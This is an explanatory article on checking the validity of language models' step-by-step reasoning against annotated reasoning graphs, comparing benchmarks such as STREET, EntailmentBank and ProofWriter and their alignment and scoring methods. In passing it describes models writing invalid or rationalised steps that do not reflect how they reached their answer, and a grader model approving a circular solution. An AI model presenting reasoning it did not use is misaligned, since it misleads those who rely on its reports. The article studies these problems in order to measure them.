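# Checking the validity of a model's step-by-step reasoning against annotated reasoning graphs

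## What is a reasoning graph, and when is a step valid?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. This started in 2022 as a prompting trick. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems once users showed them worked examples or told them to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" that write a chain of thought unprompted. A trace is the full text such a model produces while working, including dead ends and corrections.

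Benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers compare models, usually score only the final answer, but a right answer can follow bad steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, describe a shortcut in which a model writes invalid steps and guesses the answer directly from the question. Guessing is easiest to see in multiple-choice tests. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, tested two older models on law-school admission puzzles with five options each, where blind guessing earns 20%. GPT-3 got 19% and a fine-tuned T5 got 28%, and the team attributed most of those right answers to chance. Subtracting the chance rate adjusts the average score, but it can't show whether a particular right answer was derived or guessed. Numerical answers are harder to guess blindly, but a model can still reach them through bad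 steps if it has memorised the answer or its errors cancel.

STREET is one of several benchmarks that supply a reasoning graph for each problem along with the answer. A reasoning graph shows a worked derivation as a diagram, with arrows running from premises to the conclusions drawn from them. A graph that a benchmark supplies as the standard for scoring a model's reasoning is called a reference graph.

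### The clips problem as a graph

One problem in STREET comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. It concerns a girl called Natalia who sells clips. Human annotators picked out the premises of each step, with this result:

| Node | Statement | Direct premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In April Natalia sold clips to 48 friends | none (from the question) |
| 2 | In May she sold half as many | none (from the question) |
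| 3 | How many did she sell in the two months together? | none (from the question) |
| 4 | In May she sold 48/2 = 24 clips | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips | 1, 3, 4 |
| 6 | The answer is 72 | 3, 5 |

Each statement is a node, so the graph has six nodes. Each arrow is an edge, which means that one statement is a direct premise of another. The seven edges are 1→4, 2→4, 1→5, 3→5, 4→5, 3→6 and 5→6. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 are steps because each is a new conclusion. A premise may be a given fact, like statement 1, or an earlier conclusion, like statement 4 in step 5. *DAG-Math* (2025) calls 1, 2 and 3 source nodes, 4 and 5 intermediate nodes, and 6, which has no outgoing edge, a sink.

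A statement's ancestors are all the statements from which you can reach it by following edges forward. Statement 2 is an ancestor of 5, by way of 4, but it is not a premise of 5. The difference matters for scoring because a model that draws the edge 2→5 has skipped statement 4. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) calls such an edge a shortcut, unless the conclusion also depends directly on the earlier statement. So 2→5 is a shortcut, but 1→5 is not, because the addition in 5 uses the 48 again.

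Statement 3 is an odd premise because it is a question, which is neither true nor false. The STREET guidelines required annotators to include the question and the answer in every graph. This is useful because the edges out of statement 3 connect the derivation to the quantity to be found. A model that stops at 24 has answered a different question, even if everything it wrote is true.

Drawing a separate arrow from each premise also doesn't show which premises work together. Statements 1 and 2 yield 24 only in combination. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) therefore uses a hypergraph, in which a single edge runs from a set of premises to a conclusion. The set must be sufficient to derive the conclusion, and no smaller part of it may be sufficient. The paper also treats the problem text as always available, so only the model's own steps count as premises. Under that convention,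 the clips graph shrinks to 4→5→6. Graphs of the same derivation can thus differ considerably between papers without any disagreement about its logic, which matters when comparing edge scores across benchmarks.

### No cycles, and more than one order

The clips graph is a directed acyclic graph, which means that its edges have a direction and no path along them leads back to where it began. *Graph of Verification* (2025) rules out cycles on the logical ground that a statement must not support itself, even indirectly. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) give an example of circular reasoning in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. A boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and a deliberately circular solution reaches the correct answer by claiming, in grand language, that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits.

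Liu, Zhang and Lei give a different reason for acyclicity. A model writes from left to right, so no step can draw on text that does not yet exist. This is true, but it does not rule out circular arguments, because a model can assume a claim in one sentence and present it as a conclusion, in different words, three sentences later. If the two sentences become two nodes, the graph has no cycle even though the argument is circular. STREET's rule that each conclusion should appear only once is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to notice that the two sentences make the same claim.

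Every acyclic graph has at least one topological order, an order in which each premise comes before the conclusions that use it. You can find one by repeatedly listing any remaining statement whose premises are all already listed. This method fails on a cycle because each statement in it needs another to be listed first. In the clips problem, statement 3 could come after step 4, which does not use it, but steps 4, 5 and 6 have only one possible order.

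Other problems allow steps to be done in more than one order, so a numbered list is no longer an adequate record. In another GSM8K problem in STREET, Oliver trains for 4 hours on Monday, 2 hours less on Tuesday, twice Monday's time on Wednesday and twice Tuesday's time on Thursday. Thursday's step depends on Tuesday's result. Wednesday's step depends only on Monday's figure, so it can come before Tuesday's, between Tuesday's and Thursday's, or last. All three orders are equally good, but a list can show only one, and a grader who compared lists line by line would mark down the other two.

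A list also doesn't show when a step depends on more than the line above it. Oliver's total of 18 hours depends on the results for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, as well as Monday's figure from near the start of the question. Such steps are common. Ribeiro and colleagues report that over 96.5% of the nodes in their graphs have two or more incoming edges (a figure that can only refer to steps, since given facts have none). The usual kind of tree, in which each statement supports a single conclusion, wouldn't work either, because statement 1 in the clips problem supports both 4 and 5.

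### A right answer, a valid step, a sound derivation, faithful reasoning

Suppose a model writes that half of 48 is 22, and that 48 plus 22 is 72. Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is right, so the model gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only the answer.

Now suppose the model misreads 48 as 40 and writes that Natalia sold 40/2 = 20 clips in May. This step is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, even though one premise is false. If the model then computes 40 + 20 = 60, that step is also valid, although the answer is wrong.

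A sound derivation needs true starting premises and valid steps wherever the answer depends on them. For example, a model might reason that sales for April and May together are 1.5 times April's sales, so the total is 1.5 × 48 = 72. This derivation is sound, even though the number 24 never appears in it and it does not match the reference graph. It would still be sound if the model also stated, falsely, that 48 is a perfect square, as long as no step leading to 72 used that claim.

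A sound derivation that answers the question asked gives a right answer, but an unsound one can give a right answer too. The share of right answers on a set of problems can therefore overstate the share of sound derivations, but not understate it.

A sound derivation can still be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has memorised the clips problem and its answer. It writes 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, which is correct, but it recalled the 72 from memory and would have given it whatever the steps were. Another model might write exactly the same text and depend on those steps to reach its answer, so neither reading the text nor comparing it with a reference graph can distinguish the two. Liu, Fu and Wu acknowledge this limit explicitly. They treat the graph as an output artifact and make no claim about hidden reasoning. *DAG-Math*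 makes a stronger claim, citing evidence of a dependency graph inside the model before it writes anything, but scoring a model's text does not require that claim.

Validity is less clear in ordinary prose than these cases suggest, even in the clips problem. Statement 1 gives the number of friends who bought clips, and step 4 uses it as the number of clips. The step follows only if each friend bought exactly one. Nearly every reader assumes this without noticing, and the annotators evidently did too, but a strict logician would call step 4 invalid without that premise.

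Missing steps cause a similar problem. Suppose a model goes straight to 48 + 24 = 72. Lee and Hockenmaier would count that line as valid, because a reader can still deduce it from the question, but incoherent, because no earlier step explains the 24. Sun and colleagues delete essential steps from solutions and class the result as invalid reasoning. The two groups disagree about how much a single step may skip, and a definition of validity can settle this only if it includes a rule on step size.

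### Checking validity instead of judging plausibility

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should target both the validity and the faithfulness of traces. They think validity bears most directly on claims about reasoning ability. They call a trace valid if its steps are "locally correct under the rules of a given problem domain" and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

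The guide calls for mechanical checks of step validity wherever possible: recomputing the arithmetic, testing constraints, running a proof checker, or replaying a log of tool calls. A human or machine judge with a rubric is a fallback, and its verdict counts as weaker evidence. A trace can read well and still be a rationalisation written to fit the answer, so the guide sorts claims about reasoning into levels. Level 0 reports only answers. Level 1 shows a trace without testing it, which is still weak evidence. Level 2 requires a measured rate of valid steps.

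An example from Sun and colleagues supports the ranking. They asked OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra to grade the circular solution about the toy trucks, and it gave full marks. It credited the solution with an equation that the solution did not contain: the truck count plus twice the truck count equals 60. The example is imperfect, because the solution does mention that 20 and its double make up the 60. But the grader still filled in the missing derivation itself and then approved it, which is an easy mistake to make when judging plausibility.

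For Level 2 Nwadike and colleagues define two scores. Let $p_j$ be the share of the steps in problem $j$ that pass the check, and let there be $N$ problems. The step validity rate is the average of these shares, and the verified solution rate is the share of problems in which every step passes:

$$\text{step validity rate} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N}, \qquad \text{verified solution rate} = \frac{\text{number of problems with } p_j = 1}{N}.$$

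The model whose two errors cancelled took three steps, counting "the answer is 72" as the third, and only one of them passes. The problem therefore contributes 1/3 to the first score and 0 to the second, but 1 to answer accuracy. The second score is strict because a single failed step reduces a problem's score to 0.

Neither score measures soundness if the checker checks only arithmetic. The trace that misread 48 as 40 passes at every step and scores 1 on both. Its steps are also consistent with each other and with its conclusion, so it arguably meets the guide's definition of a valid trace, unless "the rules of a given problem domain" include the facts of the problem. Comparing the trace with a reference graph can reveal the misreading, because the graph's first node contains 48.

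### Conflicting uses of the same words

Lee and Hockenmaier found the terms in this field "highly unstandardized", and "faithful" is the least consistently used. They report that it most often means logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps. It can also mean that the reasoning accurately describes the model's internal process. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) uses this second sense, as do Liu, Zhang and Lei, who measure whether the model's predictions depend on the same earlier steps as the written argument. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) label a step "faithful" when the documents supplied with the question support it. They call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from process faithfulness. A step can have one without the other, as when a model actually relies on a claim that contradicts the documents.

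The meaning of "valid" varies nearly as much. In some of the works that Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed, a step is valid if it follows from earlier steps, and in others if it is correct, such as an accurate calculation. In *Graph of Verification*, a statement's validity depends on both its premises being valid and the inference, which comes close to soundness. Sun and colleagues use "valid answers" to mean right ones, but their invalid steps are those that do not follow from the question or from what came before. "Correct" can refer to an answer, a calculation or an entire trace.

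From here on, "right" and "wrong" describe answers. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. A derivation is sound if its starting premises are true and every step the answer needs is valid. "Faithful" describes only written reasoning that matches how the model actually reached its answer. *GRACE* uses the word differently, for a step that the given text supports.

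## How are reference graphs made, and how reliable are they?

Benchmark makers get reference graphs in three ways. People can read a worked solution and draw its graph, a program can generate a proof and then put it into words, or a language model can draft the graph from a question and its known answer. The choice affects every score, because a model that reasons correctly loses marks wherever the reference graph is wrong.

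### Graphs drawn by people

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 grade-school science questions with a hand-made derivation for each. The derivations are trees, with known facts at the bottom, intermediate conclusions above them and the answer at the top. In one step, the facts that a mirror is a reflective object and that reflective objects reflect light waves lead to the conclusion that a mirror reflects light waves.

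Three trained students built the trees in a drag-and-drop tool. For each question, the tool listed facts that looked relevant from WorldTree, an existing collection of science facts. The annotator combined a few of them into a first conclusion, typed it in as a new node, and kept adding conclusions until one answered the question. Annotators could also add facts missing from the list. A different person then reviewed every step. The work took about 20 minutes per question and roughly 600 paid hours in total, or about six minutes for each of the 5,881 steps.

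STREET, the source of the clips problem, reuses these trees and adds problems from four other datasets:

| Source | Subject | Questions | Steps | Who wrote the steps | Who linked them to premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science | 1,840 | 5,881 | EntailmentBank annotators | EntailmentBank annotators |
| SCONE | Actions in a toy world | 14,574 | 130,482 | A program | A program |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 1,030 | 4,666 | Came with the dataset | STREET annotators |
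| AQUA-RAT | Multiple-choice maths | 1,152 | 7,179 | Came with the dataset | STREET annotators |
| AR-LSAT | Law-school admission puzzles | 500 | 2,885 | STREET annotators | STREET annotators |

The last three rows contain the 14,730 steps that STREET's own annotators worked on. These steps are less than a tenth of the benchmark's 151,093, most of which come from SCONE.

A script first cut each question and solution into numbered pieces, mainly at punctuation marks and at the words "and" and "then". Annotators saw one step at a time, with instructions to tick every piece its conclusion needed and nothing else. They also wrote the steps for the law-school puzzles, which came without worked solutions. Each step went through two passes, with a third to break ties. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate the total at 1,467 paid hours, which is again about six minutes a step.

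### What an agreement of 0.79 means

From the first two passes the team computed a Fleiss kappa of 0.79. They treated each possible edge as a yes-or-no question: is this statement a direct premise of that one? A plain percentage of matching answers would look too good, because most pairs of statements in a long solution have no edge between them. Two annotators who ticked a few boxes at random would agree on most pairs. Kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share to expect by chance, given how often the annotators answer yes, then

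$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The clips problem illustrates how kappa relates to the number of disputed edges. It has 12 possible edges from an earlier statement to a later step, and the reference graph contains seven of them. Suppose one annotator draws those seven and another leaves out 3→5. They agree on 11 of the 12 possible edges, so $P_o$ is about 0.92. Together they marked edges as present in 13 of their 24 judgments, so $P_e = (13/24)^2 + (11/24)^2$, or about 0.50, and kappa is about 0.83. If the second annotator leaves out two edges, kappa falls to 0.67. In a graph this small, a kappa of 0.79 therefore corresponds to slightly more than one disputed edge. That is good agreement by the usual standards, but even one disputed edge means that the two graphs don't match exactly.

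The third pass settled the disputes, so the published graphs are probably better than either pass alone, but it could not correct errors that both annotators made in the same way. The agreement figure also doesn't measure whether annotators would divide a solution into the same steps, because the steps for GSM8K and AQUA-RAT were already fixed and edges can only be compared across a shared list of statements.

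### Errors that agreement does not reveal

Ribeiro and colleagues print a full example from each of the three sources their annotators worked on in an appendix, and all three examples have faults.

In the GSM8K example, Adam is 8 and Tom is 12, and the question is when their ages will add up to 44. Step 6 is that their combined age grows by 2 each year. Step 7 is that they need another 24 years between them, and step 8 divides 24 by 2 to get 12. The graph has an edge to step 8 from step 7 but not from step 6, which supplies the 2. As a result, step 6 wrongly appears unused, and a model that drew the missing edge would lose credit for doing so.

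The AQUA-RAT example asks for the speed of some birds in miles per minute. The solution correctly gets 540 miles an hour, but then multiplies by 60 instead of dividing and gets 32,400 miles a minute, which is the listed answer. The correct answer, 9, isn't among the options. The mistake was already in the source dataset, and the annotators' job was to link the solution's steps, not to correct them. The AR-LSAT example has four steps about which children can share lockers, followed by the answer with no premises, so nothing connects the reasoning to the answer.

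Three examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a reference graph can contain invalid steps and that an agreement of 0.79 doesn't rule them out.

People also leave out premises they take for granted, such as the assumption in the clips problem that each friend bought one clip. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) translated human-written explanations from three datasets into formal logic and checked whether the answers followed. On average, 58% of the explanations were invalid. For WorldTree the figure was 61%, and well over half of those would have become valid with one plausible extra premise. For a question about which trait of a bean plant does not change with its environment, the explanation included the fact that the environment affects acquired characteristics, but the answer needs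 the stronger claim that it affects *only* those.

The 61% doesn't apply to EntailmentBank, whose annotators built new derivations from WorldTree's facts, aiming to include everything a young child would need to know. But EntailmentBank counts a step as good if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer", so a good step can still have the same kind of gap. Applying formal logic also took some judgement. When Valentino and colleagues had two experts sort the same explanations into five classes, the experts chose the same class about 72% of the time.

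Better instructions seem to help annotators agree. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) describes a strict protocol for judging single steps on a five-point scale. Earlier projects had simply asked annotators whether the reasoning went wrong. Raw agreement was 9% higher than in the best earlier dataset, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 19 points higher. The datasets contained different items, so the protocol may not account for all of the improvement.

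### Generating the proof first

A program can avoid these problems by starting from the logic. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) used and extended RuleTaker, a collection built this way. A generator creates a small set of facts and rules in Datalog, a formal language for logical rules. Software then works out what follows from them and records the proofs. Finally, templates turn the facts, rules and questions into English.

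In one problem, Charlie is blue and big. The rules are that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that anyone big and young is quiet. The proof that Charlie is quiet has three steps, which show that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet. Each rule is also a node in the graph, so the conclusion that Charlie is kind has two ancestors, the fact that Charlie is blue and the rule about blue people.

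A step exists only where the software applied a rule, so nobody has to judge whether it follows. Once the generator works, producing more problems takes almost no effort. The main ProofWriter datasets contain about 100,000 questions each, too many to annotate by hand at 20 minutes a question. The program can also list every proof of an answer, which human annotators hardly ever do. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs, so an exact graph is not always the only correct one, and a fair scorer has to accept any of the proofs.

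Mistakes in generated data tend to be systematic. Tafjord and colleagues found that some of the original RuleTaker problems violated Datalog's restrictions, for instance by including the rule that if someone is not blue then Bob is happy. A bug in one of the checks had also let through a few problems in which the same fact could consistently be either true or false. The team corrected the generator and regenerated the affected data. Such a fault can affect thousands of problems, but one repair fixes them all, whereas someone has to find the missing edge in the problem about Adam and Tom by hand.

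The graphs are also exact only under a convention about statements that can't be proved. One version of the data treats these statements as false, so a proof can use the fact that something can't be proved as a premise, even though the text never states it. Another version treats them as unknown. A model that assumes the wrong convention will get both the answer and the graph wrong, even if it makes no logical errors.

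The larger drawback is that the problems are artificial. Under one typical rule, any visitor to the tiger is not nice if the tiger isn't red. When people argue, they rarely state all their rules, and they seldom use the same wording each time. RuleTaker includes a further 40,000 questions for which crowdworkers rephrased the templates in more natural language. The rephrasing loses some precision. In one paraphrase, the fact that Alan is blue became "tends to be rather blue", which doesn't strictly imply that he is blue.

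### Graphs drafted by language models

Language models can annotate natural problems in large numbers. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, needed graphs for 6,550 questions about long documents to study what makes such questions hard. Annotating them by hand would have taken about 2,200 hours at EntailmentBank's rate, and probably much longer because the documents average 110,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

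The team first collected the passages that supported each answer. A model then tried to answer the question from those passages alone, and the team kept the question only if the model succeeded all three times. The team then gave two other models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, the question, the correct answer and the numbered passages, and each wrote out the shortest derivation it could find. Software deleted duplicate steps, references to passages that didn't exist, edges that formed cycles, and steps that did not contribute to the answer.

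These checks cover only the graph's form, so they can't detect a well-formed step whose conclusion doesn't follow. Both models also had instructions to treat the given answer as correct and never judge it. If the answer were wrong, as in the problem about the birds, a model that followed these instructions would have to invent a derivation for it.

The two models worked from the same instructions and passages, and yet their graphs often differed:

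| Property of the graph | Same value | Differs by 1 | Differs by 2 or more | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 46.7% | 37.1% | 16.3% | 0.56 |
| Depth | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 0.48 |

Depth is the number of steps on the longest path to the answer. For example, to say which of two films came out first, you look up two dates and compare them. This takes three steps but has a depth of two, because neither lookup depends on the other. If one annotator adds a third parallel lookup, the number of steps changes but the depth does not, which is one reason depth matches more often than the number of steps.

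Depth does slightly worse than the number of steps on rank correlation, which measures how closely the two models agree on the order of the questions, from fewest steps to most or from shallowest to deepest. Exact matches are more likely for depth because it takes only a few values, and about a third of the questions have a depth of one. But with so few values, a difference of one level can move a question far up or down the ranking.

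For scoring, the first column matters most, because two graphs with different numbers of steps can't match step for step. If a benchmark gave credit only for an exact match, each annotator's graph would fail when scored against the other's on at least 53% of the questions, even though both annotators began with the right answer and the relevant passages. The failure rate would be higher than that, because graphs with equal numbers of steps can contain different steps or edges. Qin and colleagues did not compare edges, so their figures don't show how reliable a score with partial credit would be.

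Models agree better with annotators when the task is narrower. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model that assigned types to selected edges agreed with a panel of three annotators 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, although one of the three was also a language model.

The two studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But together with STREET's kappa, they suggest that annotators, human or machine, agree fairly well on the edges once the nodes are fixed, and less well on what the nodes should be.

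### Where one step ends and the next begins

Much of this disagreement arises because two careful annotators can divide the same argument differently and both be right. One might solve the clips problem in a single line, 48 + 48/2 = 72, instead of first working out the 24. The reasoning is the same, but node 4 disappears. The new graph has five edges, four of which are among the seven in the reference graph.

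When Dalvi and colleagues tested their own model, its trees sometimes combined two facts into an intermediate conclusion and then added a third, where the reference tree combined all three at once. Such a tree got full marks for choosing the right facts and none for its steps, although every step was valid. When the model was given only the relevant facts, about 35% of its trees matched the reference exactly, but people accepted 58% of a sample of 50. The scoring most often marked a valid tree wrong because the annotator and the model had divided the argument differently.

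A rule about step size can reduce the problem. Qin and colleagues allowed exactly one operation per step, but counted adding up or comparing many items as one operation, so Oliver's total of 4 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 18 hours is one step, not three. They also required a separate step for reading each fact and forbade a final step that only states the answer. Under these rules the clips problem has four steps: two facts to read, the division and the addition. In STREET it has three, because the facts are taken as given and "the answer is 72" is a separate step.

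Even explicit rules leave room for judgement. Qin and colleagues had two people compare the models' graphs for 40 questions without knowing which model had drawn which. On the 20 questions where the graphs had the same depth, both people found both graphs acceptable. On the 20 where the depths differed, one person accepted both graphs 18 times and the other only three times, so they often disagreed about whether a difference in depth was a fault.

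Dividing text by a mechanical rule gives the same result every time, but not necessarily sensible steps. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step and lists four common ways of dividing a model's output: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers or points of high uncertainty, and by asking another model. The choice greatly affects the number of units. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 100 long traces averaged 112 units each when divided by paragraph and 182 when divided by sentence. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a model's formatting depends heavily on its training data, so the same rule can give large steps for one model and small ones for another.

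### Which method suits which use

Generated graphs are best for questions that need an exact standard, such as whether a model can apply stated rules or whether a new scoring method works. A low score is unlikely to be caused by an error in the graph. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses ProofWriter as its main benchmark for a similar reason. It tests whether a model's internal activity reflects the structure of a proof, and ProofWriter's proofs are explicit. However, a high score on such problems is weak evidence of performance on arguments in ordinary prose.

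Human-annotated graphs are the better choice for judging individual solutions to natural problems, at least when the steps are fixed before annotators draw the edges. At six minutes a step, it is practical to annotate a test set of a thousand problems but not a training set of a million. Because STREET's examples contain faults, a single mismatched edge is a reason to look at the solution but doesn't prove that the model made a mistake.

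Model-drafted graphs suit large studies of rough properties. Qin and colleagues used theirs to test whether questions of greater depth are harder, and found that they are, slightly. An increase in depth from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop of 1.6 percentage points in the score. Random errors in depth would usually make this link look weaker than it is, so they don't undermine the finding. Such errors would matter far more if the same graphs were used to decide whether a particular solution passed.

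In a mixed approach, a model drafts the graph and a person corrects it. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which concerns long traces, one person edited 30 drafts and left most of the nodes and edges unchanged. Correcting a draft takes less work than making a graph from scratch, but it also makes the drafts look more reliable, because an editor may accept a division of the text that they would not have chosen. *ReasoningFlow* acknowledges that agreement would probably be lower if people annotated without drafts.

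## How is a model's text matched to the reference graph and scored as a whole?

To compare a model's solution with a reference graph, a benchmark first turns the solution into a graph by splitting the text into steps and finding the premises of each step. It then decides which of the model's nodes correspond to which reference nodes, usually called alignment, and compares the two graphs. A mistake at any point can lower the score of a good solution, and the score alone doesn't show where the mistake happened.

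### Asking for a graph, or extracting one

The simplest method is to make the model write its solution as a graph. In the format that Ribeiro and colleagues used for STREET, the statements in the question are numbered. The model gives each new step the next number, preceded by the numbers of the step's premises. The first step of the clips solution, for example, begins with "(1) & (2) -> (4)", followed by the sentence about 24 clips. A short program can then extract the steps and edges. T5 learned the format from training examples, and GPT-3's prompt contained at most five examples.

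A model can lose marks for handling the graph format badly. Liu, Fu and Wu found that 47.2% of the graphs from one small model, Qwen3-8B, were disconnected because the model was imitating the example in the prompt. With a different prompt, its score for edges rose from about 0.81 to about 0.92. The type of question also matters. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that models generally had more trouble producing a usable graph on GeoQA, a dataset whose conditional questions are rare in training data.

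The alternative is to let the model answer in ordinary prose and have a second model extract the graph afterwards. *ReasoningFlow* splits the text into nodes, labels the nodes, and then finds the edges. A text with 100 steps has 4,950 possible edges from an earlier step to a later one, so the extractor takes one step at a time and looks only for edges leading into it. Liu, Zhang and Lei tell their extractor to link an earlier step to a later one only if the later one uses its result, not merely because both discuss the same thing. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, the extractor also flags pairs of statements that express the same idea in different words, because a circular argument could otherwise be extracted as an acyclic graph.

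Extraction works on any text, but it adds the extractor's errors to the model's. *ReasoningFlow* measured the extractor's accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the extractor's choices that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct choices that it found). The best extractors scored 0.865 for labelling nodes against hand-annotated traces, but only 0.646 for finding and labelling edges. The edge score was 0.869 against the 30 drafts that a person had edited, but the samples differ and the editor may have left plausible mistakes uncorrected.

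An extractor may also draw edges that the model never claimed. If a model writes "48 + 24 = 72", an extractor will probably trace the 48 to statement 1 and draw the edge 1→5. In STREET's format, that edge is missing if the model writes the same sum but doesn't list (1) among the premises. The same solution can therefore produce a complete graph by extraction but an incomplete one in STREET's format, because extraction tests whether a reader can work out the premises and STREET's format tests whether the model can cite them.

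### Why a well-formed graph may not be correct

*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAP, a training method that shortens a model's reasoning by giving more credit to steps that later steps depend on. RECAP needs a graph of every solution the model writes during training. To test how good the model that extracts these graphs needs to be, the team compared six models in that role on the same 800 maths solutions.

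The first measure was the share of graphs that were well-formed, meaning that software could read them, every edge had a type, and there were no cycles. For the smallest annotator, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the share was 9.8%. It was 63.8% for both the 1.7-billion and 4-billion versions, 80.5% for the 8-billion version, 99.9% for the 32-billion version, and 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting the Qwen3 models think before answering changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

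The paper calls this rate "annotation validity", but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning steps are valid. A program that drew an arrow from each line to the next and labelled every arrow "support" would score 100% on any text.

These solutions had no reference graphs, so the team checked the content of the two best annotators' graphs against the majority vote of three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5. The two annotators had almost identical scores for form, but Haiku agreed with the majority on 77.0% of the edges in question and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only 41.9%. Each edge was a yes-or-no decision, so random guessing would have given about 50%.

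The panel isn't a perfect standard either, because any two of its members agreed only 75% to 85% of the time. But the difference also appeared in a test without the panel. With other settings fixed, training on Haiku's graphs gave higher accuracy than training on Qwen's on all four maths benchmarks, including 73.2% against 69.2% on MATH-500.

### Deciding which nodes correspond

The given facts are easy to align in STREET because they have the same numbers in both graphs. Steps are harder to align because the model may word them differently or write them in another order. Benchmarks match steps by shared premises, similar wording or symbolic equality, and often by more than one of these.

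Dalvi and colleagues align steps by their premises. For each conclusion in EntailmentBank, a program collects the given facts among its ancestors. It then compares the model's set $A$ with each reference set $B$ using the Jaccard similarity, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Each of the model's conclusions goes with the reference conclusion that has the highest similarity, or with a blank if every similarity is zero.

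This method tolerates small errors. Suppose a model reproduces the clips graph but leaves out the edge 4→5. Its total of 72 then depends on facts 1 and 3, while the reference total depends on 1, 2 and 3. The similarity is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for reference node 4, so the model's total is still matched to the reference total.

But the method doesn't check the content of a step. A model that uses statements 1 and 2 to conclude that Natalia sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips in May gets a perfect match with node 4. The method also can't distinguish nodes 5 and 6, because both rest on statements 1, 2 and 3. A faulty graph can also shift the alignment. In an example from *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a model's final conclusion has a similarity of 0.4 with the reference's final conclusion but 0.5 with an intermediate one, so the program compares it with the intermediate one.

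Comparing the wording can, in principle, catch the error about 96 clips. EntailmentBank uses BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and accepts pairs rated above 0.28. On 300 hand-scored pairs, BLEURT missed about one good match in eight (sensitivity 0.88) and accepted about one bad match in five (specificity 0.80). STREET sets the threshold at 0.25 for its science questions and law-school puzzles. Liu, Fu and Wu instead turn each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and require a similarity of at least 0.85.

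Larger models can also judge whether two texts match. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, had three models rate each pair of texts from 0 to 5 and counted a combined rating of 3 or more as a match. A rating of 3 means that the two texts make the same point but may differ in some details. That threshold seems reasonable for explanations in prose, but in maths it could match two steps that give different numbers.

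For maths, STREET uses a symbolic test. A program extracts the numbers from each step, and two steps match if their sets of numbers are equal. Suppose the reference step is "48/2 = 24", which gives the set {48, 2, 24}. The equally valid step "48 × 0.5 = 24" doesn't match it, because its set is {48, 0.5, 24}. The false equation "48 × 2 = 24" does match, because the program ignores the operation.

Symbolic matching is more dependable when the problems come from a formal system. *ReEfBench* (2026) generates logic problems from a fixed set of deductive rules. It aligns a model's step with a reference node if the proof covers the premises that the node requires, or if the two have the same formal conclusion. Matching on the conclusion alone is weak because a model can state the correct conclusion without deriving it. Applying symbolic matching to ordinary prose would also require translating each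 step into the formal language, which can introduce errors.

### EntailmentBank's scores

After alignment, EntailmentBank scores a tree's leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions, and then the tree as a whole. The leaf score covers the given facts that the tree uses. A step counts as correct only if its premises match the reference exactly. The score for intermediate conclusions covers their wording. The tree as a whole passes only if the other three scores are perfect.

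Suppose a model reproduces the clips graph but leaves out the edge 1→5. Under EntailmentBank's rules, the leaves score 1, because the model still uses statement 1 in step 4. The wording also scores 1. Two of the three steps have exactly the right premises, so the steps score 0.67, and the graph as a whole scores 0.

Dalvi and colleagues trained 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 to write such trees and tested them under three conditions. In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score as a percentage and the second is the percentage of trees with no errors of that kind.

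| Facts the model received | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant ones | 99.0 / 89.4 | 51.5 / 38.2 | 71.2 / 38.5 | 35.3 |
| The relevant ones among 30 | 89.1 / 48.8 | 41.4 / 27.7 | 66.2 / 31.5 | 25.6 |
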